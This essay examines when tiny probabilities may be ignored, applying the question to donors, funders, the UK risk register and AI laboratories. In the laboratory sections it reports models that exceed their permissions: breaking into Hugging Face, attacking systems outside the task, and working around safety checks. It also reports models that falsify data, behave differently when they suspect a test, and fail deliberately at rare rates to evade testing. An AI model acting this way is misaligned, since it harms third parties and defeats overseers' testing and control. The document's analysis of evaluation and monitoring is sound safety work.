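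In Thorstad and Mogensen's defence of shortcuts, whether it is rational to ignore long-term effects depends partly on the features of the problem. Hiring more people lets an institution do more work, but it doesn't make the distant future easier to predict. A large foundation may therefore have good reason to use simple procedures for the same questions a private donor would, and to assign its extra staff to questions that more work could answer.

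Officials may also misuse a threshold they can adjust. If an agency may lower its threshold whenever the stakes seem high enough, an official who wants to act can usually describe a catastrophe bad enough to justify lowering it, and one who wants to protect a company can say that the study would cost too much. Some legal scholars similarly argue that cost-benefit analysis is too easy to manipulate, and that officials have reasons to manipulate it, since they may want to please the firms they regulate or may have their own ideas about the public interest. This seems to favour a fixed threshold.

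Adler is not persuaded that a threshold would restrain officials. A court can easily check whether a car was going faster than 55 miles per hour or whether a president is at least 35, but not whether a chemical gives someone a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, because that figure comes from an agency's risk assessment, and those are often disputed. Using words such as "highly unlikely" instead of a number makes the threshold vaguer. An official who isn't allowed to change the threshold can often change the estimate instead. So fixing the number may achieve less than publishing the reasoning behind both the estimate and the threshold, which lets outsiders see which one has changed.

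### Borrowed and cheaper analysis

Publishing the reasoning also helps individuals. Someone who reads a good study of her area's flood risk doesn't need to spend an afternoon researching it herself. If reading it takes $5 worth of her time instead of $50, her threshold falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the same as that of the government considering a $1 million study. An institution's advantage in decision costs can therefore disappear once it shares its results, though someone had to pay for the study first. An institution that intends to publish should count all its readers' savings when it decides whether a study is worthwhile.

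Borrowing a study of the whole area has two drawbacks. The study may not fit a particular house, and if 10,000 households rely on it without checking it independently, they will all repeat its mistakes.

AI tools may reduce the time and money that analysis takes. If they cut c to a tenth for everyone, every threshold based on c/(rL) would fall by the same factor. The threshold for the person with a free afternoon would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the government's from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. But such tools help more with analysis than with measurement. Suppose $800,000 of the government's $1 million study pays for field tests and $200,000 for analysis. If the analysis becomes ten times cheaper, the study still costs $820,000, and the government's threshold falls only to about 1 in 12,000. The individual's threshold still falls to 1 in 10,000, almost as low as the government's,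 because the afternoon was all reading and arithmetic.

Easier analysis would also make the other problems worse. A wider search would put more overestimates at the top of the list, a mugger could write a convincing story more easily, and the director would have even more reports to read.

Producing estimates with less effort doesn't make the evidence behind them more precise, either. Like a human forecaster, an AI tool with an excellent record on ordinary questions might still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about very small probabilities. An institution that lowered its threshold to match the reduced effort could end up acting on differences that neither it nor the tool can detect.

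## Funders and governments deciding on AI risk

Many AI experts think there is a non-negligible chance that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People can disagree widely about the size of this chance and still put it well above a threshold for rounding down to zero. An estimate of 10% this century is a thousand times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Even the 0.1% that Kosonen assumed in her donation example is ten times that threshold.

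Funders and governments encounter tiny probabilities when they ask what one grant or policy would change, or how likely one detailed story of the disaster is. For example, the chance that a particular company's model copies itself to other computers, shuts down a power grid and then defeats every attempt to stop it might be one in a million. But there may be thousands of other stories, and dismissing each on its own repeats the mistake of treating a pandemic as a separate risk for each hour. A funder can avoid this by estimating the probability of the stories as a group. The small effect of a single grant is harder to deal with, because it stays small however one describes the catastrophe.

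### What a grant or a donation buys

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk for $1 billion is illustrative rather than measured. If it is right, and smaller sums buy proportionally smaller reductions, $100 buys a reduction of 1 in a trillion. For comparison, Thornley's *Summary* of their paper cites a 2020 GiveWell figure that the best charities helping people now save about 0.025 lives per $100, or one life per $4,000.

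| Spending | Reduction in risk | A 10% risk becomes | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people alive today | Lives the money could save through the best charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 9.999% | 80,000 | 250,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.99999% | 800 | 2,500 |
| $4,000 | 4 in 100 billion | 9.999999996% | 0.32 | 1 |

If only people alive today count, the AI spending saves about a third as many lives as the charities do in every row. A donor who gives to the charities for this reason has multiplied the probability by the stakes, without rounding anything down, and found that the money does more good there. Tiny probabilities dominate the decision only when the stakes are as large as they are with future people included. Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future lives at 10^24 or more, and on that figure a $4,000 donation to AI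 safety is worth 40 trillion lives.

A donor who finds the second calculation absurd can't avoid it by using the tail version of rounding down, because that version still counts small changes in a 10% risk. She would have to ignore the state of the world in which her own money decides what happens. With a threshold of 1 in a million, she would then ignore each $10 million grant in the $1 billion programme but not the programme as a whole.

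The assumption of proportionality can also hide useful differences between projects. Suppose the $1 billion pays for 100 projects at $10 million each. If they are all equally effective, each reduces the risk by 1 in 10 million. But if ten of them do all the good, each of those ten reduces the risk by 1 in a million, and a funder who could identify them would get the whole benefit for $100 million. Rounding every project's effect down to zero would make the effective projects look the same as the useless ones, so a funder who intends to spend the money anyway has a strong reason not to round.

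### How much checking each of them can afford

Suppose a donor thinks AI safety work has a 10% chance of being ten times as effective as in the illustration and a 90% chance of doing nothing. On average, it is still as effective as in the illustration. If she counts only people alive today, she should give her $4,000 to the other charity, which saves one life. But if she found out that AI safety work was the effective kind, giving to it would save 3.2 lives, 2.2 more than the other charity. She has a 10% chance of finding this out, so knowing for certain would be worth 0.22 lives to her, or $880 at $4,000 a life.

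The same discovery is worth $2.2 million to a foundation with $10 million to give, and $220 million to a government with $1 billion. These are upper limits, because no real study would settle the question. If a reasonably good study costs $1 million, the foundation should consider paying for it, but the donor couldn't afford it.

So the donor has a good excuse for not investigating AI risk herself, but that doesn't justify concluding that her donation would achieve nothing. She can read the foundation's study if it is public, or give to a pooled fund. If 2,500 people each give $4,000, the fund can make a $10 million grant, and its staff can investigate on behalf of all the donors.

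The foundation has less of an excuse, but its analysts may still be unable to tell a 1 in 10 million reduction from a 1 in a billion reduction. They may do better to ask first whether a project lowers or raises the risk. Training safety researchers, for instance, might help prevent a catastrophe, or some of them might go on to make AI more powerful without making it safer. If there is a 60% chance that a grant lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction is 1 in 50 million. At 50–50 it is zero, and a better estimate of the size of the grant's effect wouldn't change that.

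Analysts can sometimes learn about the direction of an effect from ordinary evidence, such as what earlier trainees ended up doing. When they find no reason to favour one direction over the other, ignoring the effect is sensible for a foundation as well as a donor.

### Paying for better evidence

A research grant can reduce risk directly and can also improve later decisions. Greaves and MacAskill use the second point to defend longtermism. According to Thornley, they argue that uncertainty about which projects are best doesn't undermine their case, partly because one can always pay for research into the question or invest the money and spend it later.

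Suppose a funder plans to spend $1 billion on one of two approaches to making AI safe. One approach would reduce the risk by 1 in 50,000 and the other would do nothing, and she has no idea which is which. If she picks at random, the expected reduction is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a $10 million study would identify the right approach 75% of the time. If she pays for the study and spends the remaining $990 million on the approach it indicates, the expected reduction rises to about 1 in 67,000. That makes the study nearly 50 times as valuable as another $10 million spent on an approach picked at random.

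The study is also more likely to succeed than most of what she could fund. It has a 75% chance of giving the right answer, and she can examine its methods and see whether other researchers get the same result. She has no such check on a grant meant to avert a catastrophe by itself, because the world will almost certainly look the same whether or not the money helped.

But the study is useful only if it can change what she does. It is worth nothing to her if she has already promised the $1 billion to one approach, or if no research could settle the question before the money has to go out. Its final benefit is also still a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Someone who rounds such reductions down to zero because they know too little has a reason to fund the study, but someone who ignores them on principle because they dislike long shots will see no value in it.

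### Why a funder might cut off the tails

The difference affects the advice that funders get. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published Clatterbuck's defence of rounding down, has built a Portfolio Builder Tool for people dividing money between causes. Users enter a budget, assumptions about what different projects cost and achieve, and an attitude to risk. They can choose to maximise expected value, follow one of two risk-averse theories, or maximise expected value after excluding the tails.

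A user who maximises expected value tends to get a portfolio that favours existential risk, although many settings give a different result. If she is instead averse to making no difference, most of the budget may go to global health and animal welfare, because projects with a high chance of achieving nothing or backfiring are penalised under her theory.

A funder who worries about making no difference can feel safer by spreading money across several charities. As Rethink Priorities explains, several charities that are at least partly independent are more likely to do some good between them than any one is alone. This helps a lot with ordinary charities but hardly at all with existential risk. If five independent projects each have a 30% chance of success, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. But if a hundred independent grants each have a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing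 a catastrophe, they have only a 1 in 100,000 chance between them, and the funder will still almost certainly have made no difference.

One reason to exclude the tails is an aversion to poorly justified probabilities, and Rethink Priorities describes rounding down as one way of acting on it. Its *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)* adds that even if maximising expected value is the correct standard of rationality, it is questionable as a procedure for ordinary, fallible people. Both reasons appeal to what people don't know or can't work out. Aversion to making no difference is different, because someone could have it even if she knew every probability exactly.

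Two funders could therefore choose the same cutoff for small probabilities but have reasons that call for different responses to better evidence. One ignores unlikely outcomes because she doesn't trust the estimates of their probability, so she should ignore fewer of them if a better study comes out. The other wants to be fairly sure that her money does something, so a better study confirming that the chance is 1 in 10 million gives her no reason to change her mind. A funder who publishes a policy on long shots should state her reason so that applicants know whether better evidence could change her decision.

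She should also say whether she is ranking the possible effects of her own grant or the ways the world might turn out. If she excludes the tails, the first ranking leaves out the chance that her grant prevents a catastrophe, but the second still includes a 10% risk of catastrophe. A foundation that cares more about what happens to the world than about its own part in it has reason to prefer the second ranking.

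### What a national risk register leaves out

Governments face a similar choice when they decide which emergencies to plan for. The United Kingdom has a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Departments estimate how likely each emergency is and how much harm it would do, and officials plot both on a chart. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the new edition covers 95 risks. The lowest of its five likelihood bands is "<0.2%", measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks.

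That band has no lower limit, so no event is too unlikely for the chart. The government leaves unlikely events out at earlier stages. According to an official account of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, an event generally entered the assessment only if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. An attack could instead be included if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. The account is undated and the government has since revised its method, so the threshold may be different now.

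Officials also leave out unlikely possibilities when they decide what each emergency would look like. They plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk after they exclude "highly unlikely extremes". This is similar to the tail version of rounding down, but it applies to each risk separately and has no stated threshold.

The government gives practical reasons. The guide to the 2026 register says that excluding the extremes allows for proportionate and effective preparations, and the older account calls the assessment "pragmatically selective". Neither claims that a rational state must ignore events below 1 in 100,000. Officials place risks that fail the test "under review" and consider them again later, which is what someone should do if they round a probability down to zero without believing it is zero.

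In some ways the procedure is better than the simple rules that philosophers discuss. Departments have to propose generic scenarios that represent a type of risk, and any description too specific for officials to assess is reviewed. This makes it harder to hide a large risk by dividing it into small ones. A government can also prepare for consequences that many risks share. Hospitals need backup generators whether a storm, a cyber attack or a faulty AI system cuts off the power, and the government can buy them without knowing how likely each cause is.

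An assessment that leaves out a risk because its effects resemble those of a likelier one may be all that planners need to cope with a disaster, but it is of little use to the people responsible for preventing one. The generator is equally useful whatever caused the power cut, but a flood barrier won't stop a faulty AI system. If the disaster is human extinction, there is no recovery to plan for, so all the value lies in prevention.

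### Where the cut-off goes wrong

A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year excludes more risks than it seems to, because it comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a century. If Kosonen's 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe were spread evenly over the next hundred years, it would be exactly at the limit, and a risk half as large would be ignored. Yet Buffon, Condorcet and Monton would all tell people to take into account a 1 in 2,000 chance of human extinction this century.

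The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If AI systems become more capable each year, most of the danger may lie more than two years ahead, and an assessment of the next two years will miss it. Sam Hilton, then affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, raised this problem about risks from new technologies in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords inquiry. He based the evidence partly on interviews with twelve current and former civil servants. The government has since returned to a five-year period for non-malicious risks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

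Another weakness is that the cut-off ignores how bad an event would be once it is bad enough to qualify. The threshold based on decision costs falls as the stakes rise. If 1 in 100,000 is the right limit for an accident that would kill 1,000 people, the limit for one that would kill all 70 million people in the United Kingdom should be about 1 in 7 billion, assuming the two cost the same to study and are equally preventable. Study costs and preventability surely differ, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if those differences offset the difference in deaths and made the same limit right for both.

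The scale for measuring harm has had the same fault. On the version that Hilton describes, each step covers roughly five times as many deaths as the one before, and the top score of 5 goes to anything above 1,000 deaths. Hilton calculates that if the scale continued, the Covid-19 pandemic would score 7 or 8, and the death of everyone in the country would score 11. Because the scale stops at 5, the chart would place both at the same height as an event that killed just over 1,000 people.

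Hilton's most serious objection is that a cut-off assumes officials can estimate the probability fairly accurately, and for new kinds of risk they can't. They may then have to exclude a risk based on a guess. The Covid-19 Inquiry's document does list "not enough evidence" as a separate reason for putting a risk under review, so officials could at least record that they were unsure. But the risk would still stay out of the assessment, just like one they have good reason to think negligible.

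Hilton thinks these gaps help explain why Britain prepared for influenza and not for a coronavirus. The example supports the complaint about evidence better than the complaint about the cut-off. New infectious diseases were on the register before 2020, but officials assumed that an outbreak would kill up to 100 people, even though academic papers available in 2017 suggested that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. A lower threshold wouldn't have corrected that, because officials had already listed the risk but hadn't looked seriously at its extreme version. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have since begun to use several scenarios when they assess the effects of some risks.

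### Where AI appears

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis, didn't say whether it would. He replied that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

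The government defines chronic risks as long-term problems, such as climate change, that gradually wear away the economy, national security or people's way of life. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response, and a separate analysis covers chronic ones. The guide to the 2026 edition still classes AI as a chronic risk. It also requires departments to show how AI could worsen acute risks, and mentions that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

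Officials have sorted AI by the kind of problem they think it is, so the absence of a loss-of-control scenario from the main register wouldn't show that the government has rounded the scenario's probability down to zero. But the sorting could have a similar effect, because loss of control might be sudden. Emergency planners work from the register of sudden events, and they may never prepare for the scenario if only another department's document describes it.

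The older rule for attacks accepted evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability, which suggests a way to include such a scenario without a reliable probability. Officials could ask similar questions about an AI system that ignores its instructions, even though it isn't a hostile state. They could ask whether existing systems can do what the scenario requires, whether they ever try to in tests, and whether current defences would stop them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can help answer these questions. Its results wouldn't establish whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they could show that a scenario has a working mechanism. Having such a mechanism was the main difference between the asteroid that people ought to worry about and the pencil that they are free to drop.

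### What a government owes the public

A private foundation may spend its money on whatever its founders care about, but a government spends other people's money, and many of those people may not accept that the interests of people in the distant future should decide how. Even so, governments don't necessarily have to ignore more unlikely catastrophes than foundations do, because they can justify some spending on them without mentioning the distant future.

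Suppose the British government will pay £2 million to prevent one death among its 70 million citizens. A programme that cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save 700 of them on average, which is worth £1.4 billion. If the programme costs £1 billion, it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The donor who could save a life for $4,000 came to the opposite conclusion about a similar reduction in risk because she compared it with the cheapest way to save a life anywhere. A government's benchmark is the far larger amount it already spends per life to protect its own citizens.

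The margin isn't large. If the true reduction is 1 in 10 million, the programme saves seven lives at a cost of over £140 million each, and the government should spend the money on something else. Nobody can currently say with much confidence which of the two figures is closer to the truth, so the calculation supports paying for better evidence first much more strongly than it supports spending the whole £1 billion at once.

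The same money could also be spent on likelier dangers. According to the 2026 guide, the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown disease is between 5% and 25% over five years. Suppose that the chance is 10%, that such a pandemic would kill 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, and that £1 billion of preparation would cut the deaths by a twentieth. The preparation would then save 1,000 lives on average, compared with 700 for the AI programme. With slightly different assumptions, the AI programme would save more. A minister has to consider both the size of the worst outcome and its low probability, because neither alone settles which programme to fund.

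Ministers may not look very hard at unlikely risks. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report, quotes evidence from David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman that any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a government's term. Preparing for it therefore brings little political reward, and the public may see the money as wasted. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the committee, who had hoped it would tackle extreme risks from technologies such as AI, complained that the British system "has a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks".

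Regulators can have the opposite bias. Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the committee that regulators get blamed for failing to stop something harmful but not for stopping something beneficial. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new medical use of AI might give an unlikely harm too much weight, while the ministers responsible for planning give an unlikely catastrophe too little. Requiring all officials to lower their thresholds would make the regulator's mistake worse.

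Outside scrutiny looks more promising than a single rule because it can correct mistakes in both directions, but it is hard to arrange when the assessment is secret. The Lords committee read one classified version and concluded that much of it didn't need to be classified. The committee wanted an independent office, led by a chief risk officer, to examine the country's preparations. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the principle of stronger accountability but promised only to consider the office further. By 2025, ministers had brought in outside experts to challenge the classified assessments. Those experts could usefully ask for the list of risks under review and the reason for each exclusion. If officials left out a risk because it was too unlikely, it may need only an occasional check, but one they left out for lack of evidence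 might be worth a study.

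## AI laboratories and rare failures of their own systems

A government that wants to know how likely an AI system is to fail depends largely on the AI laboratory that built it. The laboratory can run a model thousands of times before anyone outside has seen it, often for a few cents a run, and it holds the records of what the model did in training and earlier tests. Because it can also repair a fault or delay a release, it may be able to prevent nearly all of the expected loss, which a government facing a pandemic rarely can.

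By the formula c/(rL), these advantages should give a laboratory a low threshold. But the laboratory also causes the risk, profits from the product and bears only part of the loss. If a $1 million test could entirely prevent a possible $1 billion loss, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. If the laboratory would bear only $10 million of that loss, and counts nothing else, its threshold is 1 in 10. If the test would also delay the release and cost the laboratory $20 million in sales, the laboratory would not find the test worthwhile even if it were certain that the model would fail.

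### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose a laboratory runs a model n times and it never fails. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate, with 1.2 billion uses |
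|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure rate of 1 in a billion is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but with 1.2 billion uses a week, at least one failure within a year is practically certain. A laboratory that rounded the rate down to zero would make the same mistake as the agency that treated each of its 5,000 licences as perfectly safe.

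A laboratory can afford to show that a failure rate is below 1 in a million if each run is short. At one cent a run, the 3 million runs needed cost $30,000. But if the model works as an agent, using tools on a long task, a run might cost $10, and the same test would cost $30 million.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test of this second kind. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how Astra would have continued each one. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged none as part of a broader plan to act against the company's intentions. That result is compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a rate as high as 1 in 18,000, or 1 in 9,000 if the monitor detects only half of such cases.

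### When real use differs from the test

The bound applies only to uses like those in the test. Suppose 99.9% of real use resembles the test and the model never fails there, but it fails once in every 1,000 uses in the remaining 0.1%. The overall rate is 1 in a million, or 1,200 failures a week, and the laboratory could run its test forever without seeing one. That 0.1% may also grow, because people who want harmful answers look for methods that work and share them.

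Runs may be less independent than they seem. The query set in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) consists of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, or 7,725 in all. If a model answered all of them without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 2,600 if each paraphrase counted as a separate trial, but about 1 in 100 if the model always treated all 25 paraphrases of a query alike.

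Models can also detect that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "intentionally taking actions very rarely" among capabilities related to evading safeguards. A model that deliberately misbehaved once in a million runs would pass a 3,000-run test 99.7% of the time.

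### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have tried to estimate failure rates without waiting for a failure. An early attempt, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used very small models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton chose words and word fragments that a model produced at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model about 4 billion times on each of eight kinds of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Counting occurrences in so few runs nearly always gives zero, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

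The most successful methods used importance sampling. The tester looks for inputs that trigger the rare output, uses them more often than they normally occur, and then corrects for the added frequency. Lieder and colleagues recommend the same approach for imagined disasters. Suppose a model fails only when a question contains a word that appears in one question in a million. A tester can put the word into half her questions and then count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure.

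Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need a trigger. These fit a distribution to the numbers inside the model just before it answers, then calculate how often those numbers would produce the rare output. They were less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than counting how often the output appears in random samples. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the scrambling as random.

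*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger and so estimates the probability as zero. A laboratory that relied on such an estimate would be treating a tiny probability as zero without having decided to. The paper instead divides a rare event into stages. If 1 run in 10 reaches the first stage, 1 in 10 of those reaches the second, and so on through six stages, the event has a probability of 1 in a million. A few hundred runs at each stage may be enough for a rough estimate.

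Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied larger models and more realistic failures. They didn't just record whether a query produced a harmful answer. They estimated the probability that it would, which they call the query's elicitation probability, and looked at how the highest such probability rises as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. For large n, they find that roughly

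−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The left side of the formula has then fallen by a third, and it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the instructions |
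|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 |

A laboratory that asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including some with only 100 test queries, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, which is reassuring because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

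The researchers never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. At that ratio, a laboratory would need about 1.2 million test queries to cover one week of 1.2 billion uses. They expect longer forecasts to work too, but checking would mean generating millions or billions of queries. The method also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't allow for people who change their tactics.

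More recent work builds on this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses 30% of its queries to forecast the risk from the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a model extra training to make forecasts of its worst failures more accurate. This helps the developer decide whether to release the model, though it doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

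These methods weaken one of the better arguments for rounding down. Clatterbuck's defence applies when the evidence is too coarse to distinguish one small probability from another. A laboratory can often produce finer evidence about its own model, whereas nobody can extend a thousand years of disaster records at will. The laboratory therefore has less reason than other institutions to assume that its evidence must stay coarse.

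### What "cannot rule out" and "low" are based on

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. Roughly, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based this judgement on a few days of internal tests and the assessments of experts. OpenAI had no measured probability, but instead of rounding the risk down to zero, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

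Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. A few successes like this can show that a model is able to do something, but it takes millions of runs to show that a model almost never does something. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible standard for capabilities if the laboratory also says what evidence raised the possibility. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so the phrase means little without that evidence.

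Anthropic uses words such as "low" to describe the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview, a more capable model, very low but higher than for earlier models. It raised the rating to "low" in August and repeated that rating in the September card.

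These ratings are based mainly on arguments. The February report "argues" for its conclusion, which makes it similar to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can draw on measured rates, but it also needs reasons to expect those rates to hold in untested situations.

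Anthropic raised the rating without measuring a higher rate. The September card cites greater uncertainty after the behaviour of Anthropic's models in hacking tests came to light. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's August risk report, which said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. In effect, Anthropic became less sure that its argument was sound, which is a good reason to raise an estimate very close to zero.

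The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, or started other agents without them, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored in internal use. In these cases the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal, so the rate is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Describing that chance as "low" doesn't help much either, because one reader may take the word to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. A laboratory that can't defend an exact number could still publish a range and say which parts of it come from measurements.

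### Was the Hugging Face break-in too unlikely to consider?

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

One of OpenAI's teams had already noticed a warning sign in late May, unauthorised communication between models, but nobody alerted more senior staff to its significance. OpenAI's own report admits this, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The team didn't necessarily foresee a break-in. But it seems more likely that the people who could have asked for an estimate of the probability of an attack never learned of a reason to ask than that OpenAI made an estimate and found it too small to matter.

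The probability wasn't small, at least under the conditions OpenAI tested after the incident. The company built a "honeypot" test that combined very hard hacking problems with nearby systems the model had no permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs. At that rate, five runs have a 98% chance of revealing the behaviour.

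OpenAI's main difficulty in discovering the danger beforehand was knowing what to test. Suppose that each test takes $200,000 of staff time to build, and that 100 possible failures looked equally worrying beforehand. Testing for all of them would cost $20 million. If a break-in would cost everyone involved $50 million in total, and the tests were sure to prevent it but had no other benefit, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in was above 40%.

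A general precaution looks like much better value. Laboratories normally switch off a model's safeguards in hacking tests to find out what it can do, but they can still isolate the test computers from the internet and have someone monitor what the models do. Suppose this costs $2 million and would prevent the same $50 million loss. It is then worthwhile if the chance of any such incident is above 4%, and nobody has to imagine each one in detail. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened both isolation and monitoring. It also says, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented it.

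Other tests went wrong in similar ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. After so many incidents, no laboratory can reasonably consider an escape from a hacking test remote.

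### What outside evaluators can correct

A laboratory's own staff may interpret doubtful results in its favour, or never run a test that might delay a release. Outside evaluators have less reason to do either, and they sometimes find problems the laboratory missed. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra made no attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in a different simulation, with difficult hacking problems and apparent internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked systems outside its assignment, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

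OpenAI published these results in its system card and warned that the zero result in its honeypot test didn't show how Astra would behave elsewhere. The institute's figures are also uncertain, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

But independent evaluators also have limited runs and time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, it falsified data in none of 20,000 runs, a result still compatible with a rate of 1 in 6,700. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence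 either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

The laboratory also controls outside evaluators' access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the three Claude incidents under an agreement with Anthropic. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much better access than three days with a model, but the agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension. An evaluator that depends on a laboratory for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

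Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi praises Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it didn't have to reveal, but adds that the praise assumes it hasn't left out the worst ones. Outsiders can't check that assumption if the laboratory decides what they see. They would be better able to check it if they could choose some of the tests, publish without the laboratory's approval, and see a list of the possibilities it decided not to examine.

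Outside testing can also create risks. The environment that exposed real systems to Claude belonged to a third party. The AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and the model took unauthorised actions there. Evaluators therefore need the same precautions as laboratories.

### What a laboratory may leave unexamined

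A laboratory can't test for everything, and it has good reasons to ignore some possibilities. For example, it needn't study how a model that only sorts text, with no tools or network connection, might break into a bank's computers, because the model can't reach them. That reason no longer applies once someone connects the model to the internet.

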